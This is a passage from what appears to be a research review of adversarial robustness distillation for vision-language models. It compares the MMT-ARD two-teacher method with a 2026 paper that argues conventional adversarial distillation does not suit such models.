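Some recent work applies distillation to vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Their accuracy on classes for which they had no labelled training images is called zero-shot accuracy. *MMT-ARD* (2025) uses two teachers, one of them clean, much as MTARD does for small classifiers. It tests models with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and vision transformer image encoders, and reports that the second teacher improved robustness and raised zero-shot accuracy by 3.5 points over the baseline. Under much stronger attacks, robustness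 was about the same as the baseline's, and clean accuracy was about 1.6 points higher. The two-teacher approach therefore seems to improve clean accuracy more reliably than robustness, as it did on CIFAR-10.

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) argues that conventional adversarial distillation does not suit vision-language models, because it needs an adversarially trained teacher and a non-robust teacher produces a non-robust student. The second reason is too strong, since ARD with an ordinary teacher produced a student almost as robust as one trained on hard labels. For a large vision-language model, the practical obstacle is more likely to be that generating attacks to train the teacher multiplies an already large amount of computation.
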